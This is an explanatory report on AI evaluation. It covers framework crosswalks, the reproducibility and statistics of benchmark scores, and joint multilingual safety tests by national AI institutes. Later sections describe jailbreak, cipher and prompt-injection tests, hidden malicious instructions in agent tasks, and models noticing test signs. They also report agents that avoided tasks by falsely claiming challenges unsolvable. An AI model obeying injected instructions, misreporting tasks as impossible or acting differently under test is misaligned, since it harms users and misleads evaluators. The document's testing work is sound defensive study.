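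The Future of Privacy Forum describes the matched processes as "relevant" to NIST's outcomes. Relevance is a reasonable standard for a reading guide, but complying once would satisfy both frameworks only if the processes were sufficient to achieve those outcomes.

Robustness is a harder case because the two frameworks appear to match but leave the details of the test open. Both call for a company to check that its system still works when conditions change. AI Verify's current robustness item suggests taking a benchmark relevant to the system's use, altering the prompts with synonyms, typos or deliberate attacks, and comparing the scores. Neither this item nor NIST's framework specifies which benchmark to use, how much to alter the prompts or how far the score may fall.

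Suppose a tester in Singapore asks the hospital assistant 200 questions about medicines, and it gets 180 right. The tester then adds one typo to each question, and it gets 176 right. An American tester starts with the same 200 questions but rewrites them as a hurried nurse might, with abbreviations and missing words, and the assistant gets 150 right. Accuracy has dropped by 2 percentage points in the first test and by 15 in the second. If both hospitals allow a drop of up to 5 points, the assistant passes in Singapore but fails in America.

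Both testers have done what the frameworks require, and the crosswalk correctly matches the two items. But a shared requirement to test for robustness doesn't make the results of the two tests comparable, so the American hospital can't infer from the Singapore result how the assistant will perform with its own nurses.

Documents often transfer between the two frameworks better than test results do. A training record or a plan for handling incidents can be used unchanged in both. Some measurements can too. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that NIST suggests comparing groups' rates of favourable decisions, which AI Verify's software can do. The shortlisting rates for men and women in the earlier hiring example would therefore be evidence under either framework.

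Evidence that a company follows the law in one country does not transfer well to another. Under the first AI Verify item listed beside Govern 1 in the 2023 crosswalk, companies should follow Singapore's guidance on personal data. The equivalent item in the 2025 edition lists that guidance for companies in Singapore, while companies elsewhere should follow the laws that apply to them. A "yes" based on compliance in Singapore would therefore not be enough even for the same AI Verify item in another country.

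No American authority has to accept an AI Verify report as proof of anything. NIST warns that listing a crosswalk doesn't imply that NIST endorses the other framework, or that either framework fully covers the other. In a comment on the AI Verify Foundation's website, Wael William Diab, who chairs the ISO and IEC committee on AI, praised the ISO/IEC 42001 mapping as practical support for harmonisation, but his praise doesn't commit any certifier to accept AI Verify evidence.

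The decision usually falls to a customer, who may accept a crosswalk if the contract requires only "alignment with NIST". A more careful customer will look at what the report contains. Slides for that ISO and IEC committee, published by JTC 1 (2023), describe AI Verify as a way for organisations to demonstrate their own claims. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Sample Report* (2023), on an imaginary credit-risk model, counts a company's answers to 85 process checks as "yes", "no" or "not applicable". Matching those answers to NIST's categories doesn't make them more reliable.

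So a company can often write one policy and use it under both frameworks, but it can't assume that one test will satisfy both. Comparable results require agreement on the test. Singapore is working on this separately through ISO/IEC 42119-8, the proposed international standard for testing generative AI. According to EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts*, the standard is meant to make test results more reproducible and comparable.

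### The case for crosswalks anyway

Supporters can defend crosswalks for saving paperwork, even if companies have to repeat every technical test. A company can keep one folder of policies, training records and incident plans and label each document with the numbers from both frameworks. The saving is probably most useful to small firms, which can't afford a separate compliance team for each market. IMDA called the 2023 table a step towards harmonising frameworks and reducing the cost of meeting several sets of requirements.

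Crosswalks also expose gaps, and IMDA seems to have been one of the first to benefit. The 2025 edition of AI Verify has an item that fits each of the six placeholders from 2023:

| NIST category with a placeholder in 2023 | Subject of the AI Verify item that seems to fill it |
|---|---|
| Govern 1 | An inventory of AI systems and their resources (9.12) |
| Map 1 | The purpose of a system and the laws and norms where it will operate (9.2) |
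| Map 2 | Scientific integrity and test design (4.10) |
| Map 5 | Regular feedback from people who operate or deploy the AI (9.10) |
| Measure 3 | Risks that the company can't measure or remove (4.7) |
| Manage 2 | The resources needed to manage risks, and alternatives to using AI (9.11) |

The 2025 crosswalk supports all of these pairings except the last, which has no entry. The inventory item also lists data, tooling, computing and human resources, as ISO/IEC 42001's annex does. This is better than a table that only records similarities, because companies in Singapore are now asked under AI Verify for things that NIST and ISO already asked for elsewhere.

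There is much less evidence that companies use crosswalks in this way. The law firm Rajah & Tann Asia's *Singapore Launches New Global AI Initiatives at ATxSummit 2025* suggests that businesses test their systems with AI Verify to check them against more than Singapore's standards, but this is advice to clients, not a report of what any client did. Microsoft and BSA, a software industry group, supplied their own crosswalks to NIST, so some companies evidently think crosswalks are worth the effort, though they may also value the publicity.

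In its own comparison, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law found that AI Verify, NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 complement each other because they serve different needs, including risk management, system testing and certification. A company therefore has reason to use more than one of them, and a crosswalk would help it avoid duplicating documents. But no company appears to have published how much time or money a crosswalk saved.

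## When two evaluations measure the same thing

A crosswalk can match two requirements to test for robustness even though the scores come from very different tests. A hospital that wants to rely on a foreign score needs to know whether its own testers would have measured the same thing. That depends on four properties:

- *Repeatability* is how closely results agree when the same people repeat the same procedure with the same equipment, in the same place, over a short time.
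- *Reproducibility* is how closely results agree when the place, the people and the equipment change.
- *Comparability* means that a difference between two scores reflects the things under comparison, such as two models, and not the way each tester got the score.
- *Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the concept it claims to measure.

The first two definitions follow the vocabulary that OIML, the international organisation for legal metrology, publishes for measurement of every kind.

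Suppose a London laboratory tests the model behind the hospital assistant with 200 multiple-choice questions about dangerous combinations of medicines. It runs the test three times in one day and the model gets 159, 160 and 161 right, so the result is repeatable. A Singapore laboratory runs the same file, but the model gets only 142 right because the company hosting it for the laboratory cuts off long answers. The laboratory switches to another host and the model gets 158 right, and only then is the result reproducible.

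The hospital then looks at a rival model, whose maker reports 85 per cent on the same questions. The maker gave its model three attempts at each question and counted the question as correct if any attempt succeeded. The two models' scores aren't comparable, even if both can be reproduced exactly.

The test also has a validity problem because it gives the assistant four options, one of which is the correct warning. A nurse will ask how to give a drug, and the assistant has to mention the dangerous combination unprompted. It might choose the right option 80 per cent of the time but raise the warning in only half of real conversations. Other laboratories could reproduce the 80 per cent result without learning how safe the assistant is on a ward.

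A test can also be valid but hard to reproduce. Pharmacists who spent a day playing nurses would measure something closer to what the hospital cares about, but another group of pharmacists would probably get a different number. Hoffmann's *Getting the Measure of AI* reports that organisations don't know how to choose the right metrics for AI, and that experts NPL brought together favour measuring whole systems and their real-world effects. This should make evaluations more valid but probably less reproducible, because hospitals differ from each other more than copies of a question file do.

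Researchers use "reproducibility" inconsistently. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (2025) adopts the definitions of the ACM, a computing society. In these, "reproducibility" means that a different team gets the same result with the original procedure and measuring system, and "replicability" means that the result holds when the measuring system changes too. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) instead uses "reproducibility" for consistency across different wordings of a question. It scored GPT-5 at 0.962 for reproducibility and 0.932 for repeatability. A metrologist would expect the reverse, with results varying more when conditions change. A contract that asks for a "reproducible" evaluation should therefore state what must stay the same and what may change.

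### Running the same test again

Some AI tests give different scores when they are repeated under the same conditions. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes 23 runs of LiveMCPBench, a test of how well agents use software tools, with the same 95 tasks and configuration. Scores ranged from 57.9 to 76.8 per cent, with an average of 69.4. The agent approached the tasks differently each time, and the judge model wrote new marking criteria for each run. If the original tester reported 75 per cent and a foreign laboratory got 60, both might have run the test in the same way.

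The total score can also stay steady while results on individual prompts change. For *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), researchers had the same judge model re-mark a fixed set of answers. The total moved by only about a point, but the outcome changed for 21.2 per cent of the prompts. This is a serious problem for a hospital that wants a list of the questions its assistant gets wrong, though one that only wants an average can accept it.

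### What can change while the model's name stays the same

Two reports on "the same model" may describe quite different tests. At least eight things can move the score:

- *The prompt.* Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* compares four programs for running GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. Their instructions to the model differ, and so do their default settings for how much randomness to allow in its answers.
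- *Reasoning effort.* Many models can work on a problem for a longer or shorter time, and longer usually helps. Epoch AI found that one host did not receive this setting correctly, so the model performed the same at all three levels.
- *Attempts.* Suppose a model has a 60 per cent chance of answering each question correctly. With three attempts, it scores about 94 per cent if one success is enough and 22 per cent if it has to succeed every time.
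- *The grader.* For *CARE-MH* (2026), researchers replaced the outdated judge models in a mental health benchmark with newer ones, which gave lower scores to identical answers.
- *The hosting provider.* Several companies may host the same open model. Epoch AI found that some returned empty or shortened answers, and that hosts had more trouble with newer models.
- *Safeguards.* A model that refuses a hacking task usually gets the same zero as one that can't do it.
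- *Tools.* An agent runs inside a "scaffold", software that supplies its tools and instructions. According to Epoch AI, changing the scaffold made a difference of up to 11 per cent for GPT-5 and 15 per cent for Kimi K2 Thinking on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems.
- *Awareness of the test.* A model may behave differently if it notices signs of a test. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, recall that error messages in AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks, showed models a file path containing the word "benchmark".

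Even a single developer may change several test conditions between releases. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* traces how Anthropic ran SWE-bench Verified. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 489 of the problems with three tools, including one for planning. For Claude 4, Anthropic ran all 500 problems, removed the planning tool and turned reasoning off. It turned reasoning back on for Opus 4.6 and averaged 25 trials, then went back to averaging five for Opus 4.7. Each change may have been sensible, but a chart of the published scores would mix progress in the models with changes to the test.

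Some causes of different results are harder to see. The software that runs a model on a company's computers can alter the model's answers through hidden default settings and tiny differences in arithmetic. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) reports shifts large enough to change the ranking of models, and finds that researchers rarely document which software they used. The computer on which an agent does its tasks can also affect the result. Anthropic explains that a strict memory limit can end a task the agent would otherwise have completed, just because memory use spiked for a moment.

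The choice of scorer may deserve the most attention in safety tests. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) combines several sets of harmful prompts with several scorers and compares the resulting estimates of how often models respond unsafely. The estimates typically varied by 15.5 percentage points when the scorer changed and by 9.9 when the prompts changed (median standard deviations). Scorers disagreed most about HarmEval, whose makers selected prompts for toxic wording, and less about sets built around specific, checkable answers. Two governments could therefore reduce disagreements between their results by sharing a scorer and by choosing prompts with checkable answers.

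Simple tests can still give similar results when different organisations run them. When Epoch AI tried different prompts and settings with one model on GPQA-Diamond, average scores ranged from 74 to 80 per cent, a spread that could easily be due to chance with so few questions. A separate Epoch AI analysis found no significant difference between its own GPQA results and those that developers had reported for their leading models. That is reassuring about multiple-choice tests, but a test of this size could miss a difference of a few points, and agent tests have more settings to get wrong.

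### Is 80 per cent different from 76?

Suppose the London and Singapore laboratories have agreed on all their settings, but each writes its own 200 questions about medicines. They test the same model, and London reports 80 per cent while Singapore reports 76.

A score based on a limited number of questions has a standard error, a measure of how far chance typically moves it from the model's long-run rate. If a model gets a share *p* of *n* independent questions right, the standard error is

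√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

The standard error for London is √(0.80 × 0.20/200), or about 2.8 percentage points, and for Singapore it is about 3.0. The standard error of the gap between them is √(2.8² + 3.0²), or about 4.1 points, slightly larger than the 4-point gap itself. If the model were equally good at both laboratories' kinds of question, the laboratories would still see a gap at least this large about a third of the time.

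Researchers usually call a gap significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5 per cent of the time. The gap then has to be at least 1.96 standard errors. With scores of 80 and 76 per cent, that requires

*n* = 1.96² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.76 × 0.24)/0.04²

or about 820 questions for each laboratory. Even this is optimistic as a plan. If the true difference were 4 points, two runs of 820 questions would reach the threshold only about half the time, because chance would shrink the observed gap as often as it enlarged it. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, each laboratory would need nearly 1,700 questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out how evaluators can apply statistics of this kind to language models.

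The laboratories can't conclude that they agree, either. The 95 per cent range for the difference between them runs from about 4 points in Singapore's favour to 12 in London's. A regulator that accepts a foreign score only if it is within 5 points of a local one would not have enough evidence to decide.

Sharing the questions would make it much easier to tell whether the laboratories' set-ups differ. Suppose both laboratories use the same 200 questions and again report 80 and 76 per cent. The model gets the same result in both places on 188 of them, succeeds only in London on ten and succeeds only in Singapore on two. If the set-ups were equivalent, those 12 disagreements should divide roughly evenly. A split at least as uneven as ten to two, in either direction, would happen by chance only about 4 per cent of the time. The laboratories would therefore have good reason to look for a cause,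 and could start with the transcripts for those 12 questions.

More questions reduce only the effects of chance. If the Singapore host is still cutting off long answers, 10,000 questions will give the laboratory a very precise score for the truncated answers. The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. A model may get twenty questions about one patient's record wrong for the same reason, so they provide less information than twenty questions about different patients.

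### NIST AI 800-3: two kinds of accuracy

In one sense, the London and Singapore scores don't conflict. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes two meanings of "accuracy". *Benchmark accuracy* is how well a model does on one fixed set of questions. *Generalised accuracy* is how well it would do on all the similar questions the testers might have included.

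The model could have a benchmark accuracy of 80 per cent on London's questions and 76 per cent on Singapore's, since the benchmarks are different. The laboratories disagree only if both are estimating generalised accuracy. The standard errors of 2.8 and 3.0 points apply to estimates of generalised accuracy.

Two imaginary models show why the distinction between benchmark and generalised accuracy matters. The first always gets the same 160 of London's questions right and the same 40 wrong. Its benchmark accuracy is 80 per cent, and running the test again gives no new information. But its generalised accuracy still has a standard error of 2.8 points, because it might have scored higher or lower on 200 other questions. The second model has an 80 per cent chance of answering any question correctly. Ten runs through the same questions would reduce its standard error to about 0.9 points for both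 kinds of accuracy. Real models fall between the two, so a laboratory has to find out whether to spend money on more questions or more runs.

NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, points out that the usual formula makes the uncertainty range for benchmark accuracy too wide. The formula does give a valid range for generalised accuracy, which testers can narrow by running each question several times.

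To narrow it further, NIST recommends considering generalised linear mixed models, a kind of regression common in other fields but rare in AI evaluation. A simple version looks like this:

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *a* − *d*

Here *p* is the chance that a language model answers a question correctly, *a* is the model's ability and *d* is the question's difficulty. A model with an ability of 1.5 has an 82 per cent chance on a question of difficulty 0 and a 38 per cent chance on one of difficulty 2. The analyst estimates abilities and difficulties together from all the models' results, and treats the difficulties as draws from one larger population of questions.

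The regression then separates variation between questions from variation within a question. The first arises because some questions are harder for the model than others, and the second because the model gives different answers to the same question on different attempts.

NIST applied this to 22 frontier models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond; BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks; and Global-MMLU Lite, which compares languages. The regression gave similar estimates of generalised accuracy to the simpler methods, but with narrower ranges. On GPQA-Diamond, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. For those pairs, a buyer could say that one model had done better on the benchmark's questions, but not that it would do better on similar ones.

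Separating the variance also revealed differences between tasks with similar average scores. A group of models scored roughly 83 per cent on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about simple tables of data and the other about whether arguments are logically valid. On the tables task, the models were more consistent across repeated attempts at the same question, but their performance varied more between questions. A laboratory that wanted a more precise score would therefore gain relatively more from adding questions to the tables task and from repeating runs of the logic task.

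NIST also found only a weak relationship between GPQA-Diamond's human difficulty ratings and how hard the questions were for the models. The models may struggle with different things from people, or the ratings may be wrong. Either way, two laboratories can't make their tests comparable just by asking experts to write questions of "medium" difficulty.

The regression depends on assumptions that the data may not meet, and NIST claims good results only when analysts specify it well. A more basic problem for use abroad is that generalised accuracy extends a result only to questions similar to those in the test. Someone who knows hospitals in both countries has to judge whether questions from British hospitals are similar to those that nurses ask in Singapore, because no statistical method can establish that.

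### Advice from ten members

The international Network has started to agree on how to run such tests. Members met in San Diego in December 2025, and UK AISI later published eight areas of consensus. The members agreed, among other things, that evaluators should state their objective in advance, describe their methods well enough for others to replicate the results, include estimates of uncertainty and consider different languages and cultures. They did not settle how flexible a template for evaluation reports should be, which information evaluators should keep secret, or how to test whole systems rather than models.

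NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) calls the consensus preliminary and links it to CAISI's work, including the draft AI 800-2. It also says that CAISI will keep advocating American interests in the Network, so members are cooperating on methods while keeping their national aims.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science issued more detailed guidance, *Best Practice*, when its members met in Seoul in July 2026. It is for third-party evaluators who use existing automated tests of language models. It takes its design principles from NIST's draft AI 800-2 and leaves much of the detail to that document.

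Other parts of the document use British and Singaporean work. The advice on capability elicitation draws on a UK AISI protocol. The Network refers evaluators to IMDA's Starter Kit for matching metrics to a business's needs, choosing the number of trials and using automated graders. It also recommends software such as Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot. An evaluator in any of the three countries would recognise much of the document, which should make it easier to adopt than one written by a single government.

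The Network's most useful rule is that all results in a comparison should be scored with the same criteria and graders. Depending on their purpose, testers may give every model the same prompts or adapt the prompts to find the most each model can do.

This advice is sensible, but two laboratories can follow it and still get different scores for the same model if one holds the prompt constant and the other improves it. Each laboratory needs to know the purpose of the other's evaluation.

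**Separate questions for practice and for the final score.** If a laboratory tries 20 prompts on the same questions and reports the best result, part of that result is luck. The Network therefore recommends dividing the questions into three groups with no overlap:

| Group | Suggested size | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory set | About 2 to 5 questions | Trying things by hand and reading the answers |
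| Tuning set | Usually 70 to 80 per cent of questions | Improving prompts and settings |
| Evaluation set | Usually 20 to 30 per cent of questions | The final score only |

Setting questions aside for tuning protects the score from luck in choosing a prompt but makes it less precise. If London divides its 200 questions this way, it may have only 50 left for the final score, and the standard error rises from 2.8 to 5.7 points. If a quarter of the questions are kept for the final score, London would need about 3,300 in total to have 820 for that purpose. The Network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and notes that a laboratory with a very large set doesn't need to use so much of it for tuning. For small, specialised benchmarks, though, evaluators will have to choose between careful tuning and a precise final score.

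To detect a faulty host, the Network suggests that evaluators compare early results with the developer's published scores and investigate any large discrepancy. This could have caught the Singapore laboratory's problem with shortened answers. But if independent evaluators look for mistakes only when they disagree with the developer, their final results will tend to move towards the developer's figures, including any that are wrong. The Network doesn't discuss this risk.

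### Keeping and reading the logs

The Network wants evaluators to keep complete logs of what went into the model, what came out and what the judge model did with it. They should also record the model version, the host, the exact version of the test code and all the settings, and label each run as debugging, development or final. The labels make it harder to present a lucky trial run as the official result.

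Testers can use logs to check whether a low score measures what they think it does. For example, Dubois and colleagues, who include researchers from UK AISI and CAISI, ran agents on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, with ten attempts at each. The scores were unexpectedly low. When the researchers read some of the transcripts, they found agents that called a step "too dangerous" or stopped halfway through.

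The researchers first searched the logs for phrases such as "not able" and "sorry", but this missed many refusals that were worded differently. They then had a language model sort the transcripts into four categories: a genuine attempt, a partial refusal followed by real progress, avoidance without an open refusal, and a persistent refusal. On 400 transcripts that the team had labelled, the automated labels were right 99.0 per cent of the time. During this check, the researchers also found agents that gave up and claimed the challenge was unsolvable, so they added this behaviour to their definition of avoidance.

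Dubois and colleagues turn this experience into seven steps:

1. Define the purpose of the analysis.
2. Organise the logs in a database.
3. Explore them by hand and with software.
4. Turn the general question into one about specific signs, such as refusals.
5. Build a scanner, a program or model that looks for those signs.
6. Check the scanner against human judgements.
7. Use the results.

A foreign government worried about cyberattacks needs to know whether an agent refused a task or tried and failed. An agent that refuses may still have the skill, and an attacker who gets past its safeguards could use that skill. A low score caused by refusals would be evidence of how the agent behaves with its safeguards on, but not of its hacking ability. Testers who spot the refusals can run those tasks again with better elicitation.

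Log analysis has reproducibility problems of its own, because the scanner is often another language model. The researchers list several unanswered questions, including how much a scanner's output varies when it reads the same logs twice. Log analysis also can't recover information that nobody recorded. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) identifies missing context, such as instructions or actions, as the most common obstacle. Two laboratories that want to check each other's work should therefore agree on what to log before they start.

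### What the Network left out

The July document covers only automated tests that somebody else has already built, and mostly tests of capability. It excludes:

- agents, although the Network says many of the practices apply to them;
- red teaming;
- propensity tests, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way;
- assessments by specialists and studies of human uplift; and
- the interpretation of results.

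These exclusions rule out much of what Britain and Singapore test. The guidance applies to the 200 questions about medicines, but not to the 500 attempts to extract a patient's data, which are a form of red teaming. It also doesn't cover UK AISI's simulated attacks on company networks, which use agents, or IMDA's new methods for checking what an agent does during a task.

The Network has reason to start with automated tests, because new evaluators are likely to run these first and members would have needed much longer to agree on everything else. Some members have begun to explore the remaining areas separately. Singapore's institute has written about testing complete systems, and UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says that future joint work will pay particular attention to agents.

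The Network's advice doesn't cover how to interpret scores, and better test methods won't fill that gap. Its members share advice on producing one kind of score but haven't agreed on what score is acceptable. A Singapore hospital could receive a British report that followed every recommendation, with 80 per cent accuracy, a standard error of 2.8 points and complete logs. It would still have to decide whether a wrong answer to one question in five was tolerable, and the Network's advice wouldn't oblige it to reach the same decision as a hospital in London.

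## What happened when national institutes ran the same tests

Members of the Network had tested the same models together before they published their best practices. They reported on three joint exercises, in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. The models are now old, and the institutes were more interested in how to test than in the scores. But the exercises show what can happen to a result when testers in another country help produce it.

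### Three institutes and one model

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama-3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone can download. They used three public benchmarks (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024): GSM8K, a set of school maths problems; SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer; and MMMLU, which covers fourteen languages. The testers used Inspect and Moonshot, and their technical staff met weekly.

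For GSM8K, all three teams showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. Singapore's first score was 89.9 per cent, while the US had 96.4 and the UK 94.8. The teams then exchanged code and logs and read the transcripts together. They found that they had extracted the final answer from the model's text in different ways and set different limits on the length of its reasoning. Once they fixed these differences, Singapore's score rose to 96.2.

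Singapore's error rate fell from 10.1 per cent to 3.8 per cent without any change to the model, because more than 60 per cent of the apparent mistakes had come from the test. If Singapore had worked alone and published only the score, a foreign reader could not have known this.

A small gap of 1.6 points remained between the UK and US scores. The UK reported a margin of 0.6 points and the US reported 0.5. If these are standard errors, the gap is about twice its own standard error, which is borderline evidence of a real difference. The US and Singaporean teams had used the same eight examples, and their scores were only 0.2 points apart, so the choice of examples may have mattered.

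On SQuAD2.0 the teams deliberately wrote different prompts to see what would happen:

| Institute | Worked examples | Step-by-step reasoning | Instructions | Score (F1, %) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | None | No | Basic | 73.3 |
| Singapore | Four | No | Basic | 77.5 |
| US | None | Yes | Detailed | 82.7 |

F1 combines the precision and completeness of the answers. This time there was no bug to fix. The American team had put more work into getting the model to perform well, and its F1 score was more than nine points higher than the British team's. The American team changed both the reasoning and the instructions, so the reports can't show how much each contributed to the gap.

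Only the American institute ran MMMLU. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the institute had given it worked examples in English, whatever the language of the question. Members concluded that native speakers should help design such tests.

The British and American institutes also tested an Anthropic model together that autumn. Hersey (2024), in *First steps for world's AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty*, counted this and the three-way exercise as the first real signs of collaboration between institutes. Hersey doubted the collaboration would last, because Britain seemed to be moving away from making developers submit models for testing and the American institute's future was uncertain. A test of a model that isn't public is also harder for other countries to check than a test of Llama, because they need the developer's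 cooperation to repeat it.

### Do safeguards hold in ten languages?

The full report on the second exercise, Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, lists nine participating members: Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. Singapore and Japan led the work on languages, and the UK led a smaller part on cybersecurity. An earlier summary, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), also credits the US with input on cybersecurity.

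The institutes tested two downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The full set had 699 prompts: 400 from AILuminate, 48 from a Japanese safety dataset and 251 attempts at jailbreaking or prompt injection (inserting an instruction that overrides the model's original ones). In some languages, the institutes used only part of the set. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking.

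Singapore gave the models the prompts in all ten languages and had a third model judge the responses. Speakers of each language at the institutes then graded the same responses, and their grades counted if they differed from the judge model's.

On average, 85.1 per cent of one model's responses were acceptable and 73.7 per cent of the other's. Most languages scored slightly lower than English, and none scored more than about 10 to 15 per cent lower. Protection against jailbreaking was the weakest area. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model responded acceptably to only about half of the jailbreaking prompts. On privacy, though, both models did worse in English than in some other languages.

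The Frontier Model Forum's industry brief *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) cites the exercise when explaining that safety training can weaken outside English. Vij and colleagues call the results only indicative because they graded just one run in each language. The details from each institute give several more reasons to be careful about the comparison.

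### What translation and culture did to the scores

Translation can change what a prompt asks for. One English prompt asked a model to "forge" someone's handwriting, but the Malay version used *menyalin*, which just means "copy". A model that refused the English prompt but helped with the Malay one might have had equally strong safeguards in both languages. Another prompt asked for the Spanish translation of the English word "Hello". The translator had changed it to the Malay spelling "Helo", and the model declined because that isn't an English word.

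The law can also change what a prompt tests. Canada's institute graded the Cantonese responses with Hong Kong immigrants in Canada in mind. One prompt was meant as a harmful request for copyrighted poetry, but the copyright on T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* had expired in Canada in 2016. The request was therefore lawful for those immigrants, and a refusal would have been merely unhelpful.

Models didn't always reply in the language of the test. One answered half the Cantonese prompts entirely in English and most of the rest in Mandarin. Japan found that 62 per cent of one model's responses to the AILuminate prompts were in English. The scores still reflect what a Cantonese or Japanese speaker would have received, but they are weaker evidence of how safely the models write in those languages.

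A model can also appear safe because its language skills are poor. Canada's Telugu grader marked many responses as harmless because they were irrelevant to the question. In French, one attack used a simple cipher to hide a question about the first crewed Moon landing, and told the model not to discuss space travel in depth. The model decoded it as a question about the world's largest country, and its response counted as acceptable. A more capable model might have decoded the question correctly and then broken the rule.

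Some differences between languages were real. When asked about a neighbour who was making unlicensed firearms, a model advised English speakers to keep away and tell the authorities, but advised Farsi speakers to talk to the neighbour. South Korea's institute counted 98 cases in which a prompt injection worked only in Korean and 29 in which it worked only in English.

Vij and colleagues attribute more than 80 per cent of the mismatches between English and other languages to differences in what the models wrote. Differences between graders would then explain most of the rest. For example, the French and English graders saw similar responses about disabling copyright protection, but only the French grader thought the details were specific enough to act on.

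### The judge missed half the failures in Japanese

The judge model and the human graders disagreed on more than 5 per cent of responses in six of the ten languages. Disagreement was highest for Japanese, at 18.9 per cent, followed by Telugu, at 15.0 per cent. The judge model often accepted responses that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information.

Japan's institute published enough detail to show how much this mattered. For one model, human graders found 81 unacceptable responses among 400. The judge found 41 of these and no others, so on its own it would have put the model's failure rate at about 10 per cent instead of 20. For the other model, the judge found 11 of 30 failures.

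The judge could therefore help Japanese testers find some bad responses, but they couldn't use its score as a measurement. It found about half of the first model's failures and just over a third of the second's, so no single correction to its score would work for both.

In Farsi, the judge often missed refusals that did not come at the start of the response. Farsi refusals tend to begin with an explanation, which the Canadian graders attributed to politeness. A scoring rule that worked in English therefore made the model look less cautious in Farsi than it was.

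Human grading had weaknesses too. Several languages had only one grader. South Korea used four, who disagreed significantly in several cases, and one reviewer sometimes gave a different grade on a second reading. The Japanese graders could also see which model had written a response and the judge's assessment of it. That assessment may have influenced them, in which case independent graders would have disagreed with the judge more often.

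The cybersecurity part went more smoothly because the institutes had learned from the maths test. They agreed on prompts in advance and put everything in Inspect. Britain ran 800 attempts at Cybench tasks and 130,000 at a French benchmark, and other members studied the records. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes says this sped up the review, but because one institute ran everything, the exercise didn't show whether another would have got the same scores.

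### Agents, tools and a longer list of things to translate

The third exercise, published in July 2025, tested agents. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists the participants as Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. It doesn't explain why the United States is not on the list, and neither does *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025). Japan AISI counts ten countries, one more than the list. The testers did use American work, since CAISI had written their version of Cybench and the agents that attempted it.

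Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The languages were those of the second exercise without Cantonese and Malay, plus Hindi. The agents worked with simulated tools, such as a program that pretended to send an email. There were three kinds of task, and a safe agent had to do something different in each:

- A malicious user asks for something harmful, such as a fake identity. The agent should refuse.
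- A harmless user asks the agent to read a file or website that contains a hidden malicious instruction. The agent should not carry out that instruction.
- A harmless user makes a vague or risky request, such as posting a list of tweets when one contains a password. The agent should leave out the password or ask what to do.

Across the nine languages, a large closed model passed 46 per cent of the tasks on average and a smaller open one passed 23 per cent. Both rates were well below those in the second exercise, although that exercise used different models and tasks. Only the large model did better in English than in other languages.

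Tools are harder to translate than questions. Canada's testers wrote people's names in Telugu script in both the tasks and the tools. Some agents converted a name back into English letters before searching for it, so the tool found nothing. Singapore's testers saw the same problem in Hindi, where one agent translated the names and failed, while another left them unchanged and succeeded. A hospital could learn little from either failure about whether the agent would protect patients' data.

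The testers also tried to make the tasks realistic for each country. For Hindi, they replaced M-Pesa, a Kenyan mobile payment service, with Airtel Money. This probably made the test more valid for Indian users, but it also gave the Hindi and Kiswahili agents slightly different tasks.

Incompetence could lower or raise an agent's score. An agent that couldn't work its tools failed the vague requests, but it could pass a task with a hidden malicious instruction because it never managed to carry the instruction out. Both agents resisted hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English. Canada's institute thinks this was because they were worse at following Farsi instructions, and it expects them to become less safe in Farsi as their Farsi improves. France's institute recommended a separate pass rate for each kind of task, which would at least keep a single average from hiding these effects.

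### When the same total hides different answers

The third exercise now had two judge models, and the human graders' main grading sheets did not include the judges' verdicts. On average, one judge disagreed with the humans on about 23 per cent of tasks and the other on about 28 per cent, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*.

Japan's figures for one agent in English show why an overall score is a poor check on a judge:

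| Kind of task | Number of tasks | Passes according to humans | Passes according to the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious user | 93 | 46 | 61 |
| Hidden malicious instruction | 38 | 25 | 10 |
| Vague or risky request | 25 | 17 | 17 |
| Total | 156 | 88 | 88 |

Humans and the judge gave the agent the same total, 56 per cent. But based on pass counts calculated from the percentages that Japan reported, they must have disagreed on at least 30 tasks. The judge was too lenient on tasks with malicious users and too harsh on tasks with hidden instructions, and these errors cancelled out in the total. Two countries that compared only their totals would conclude that the judge was excellent.

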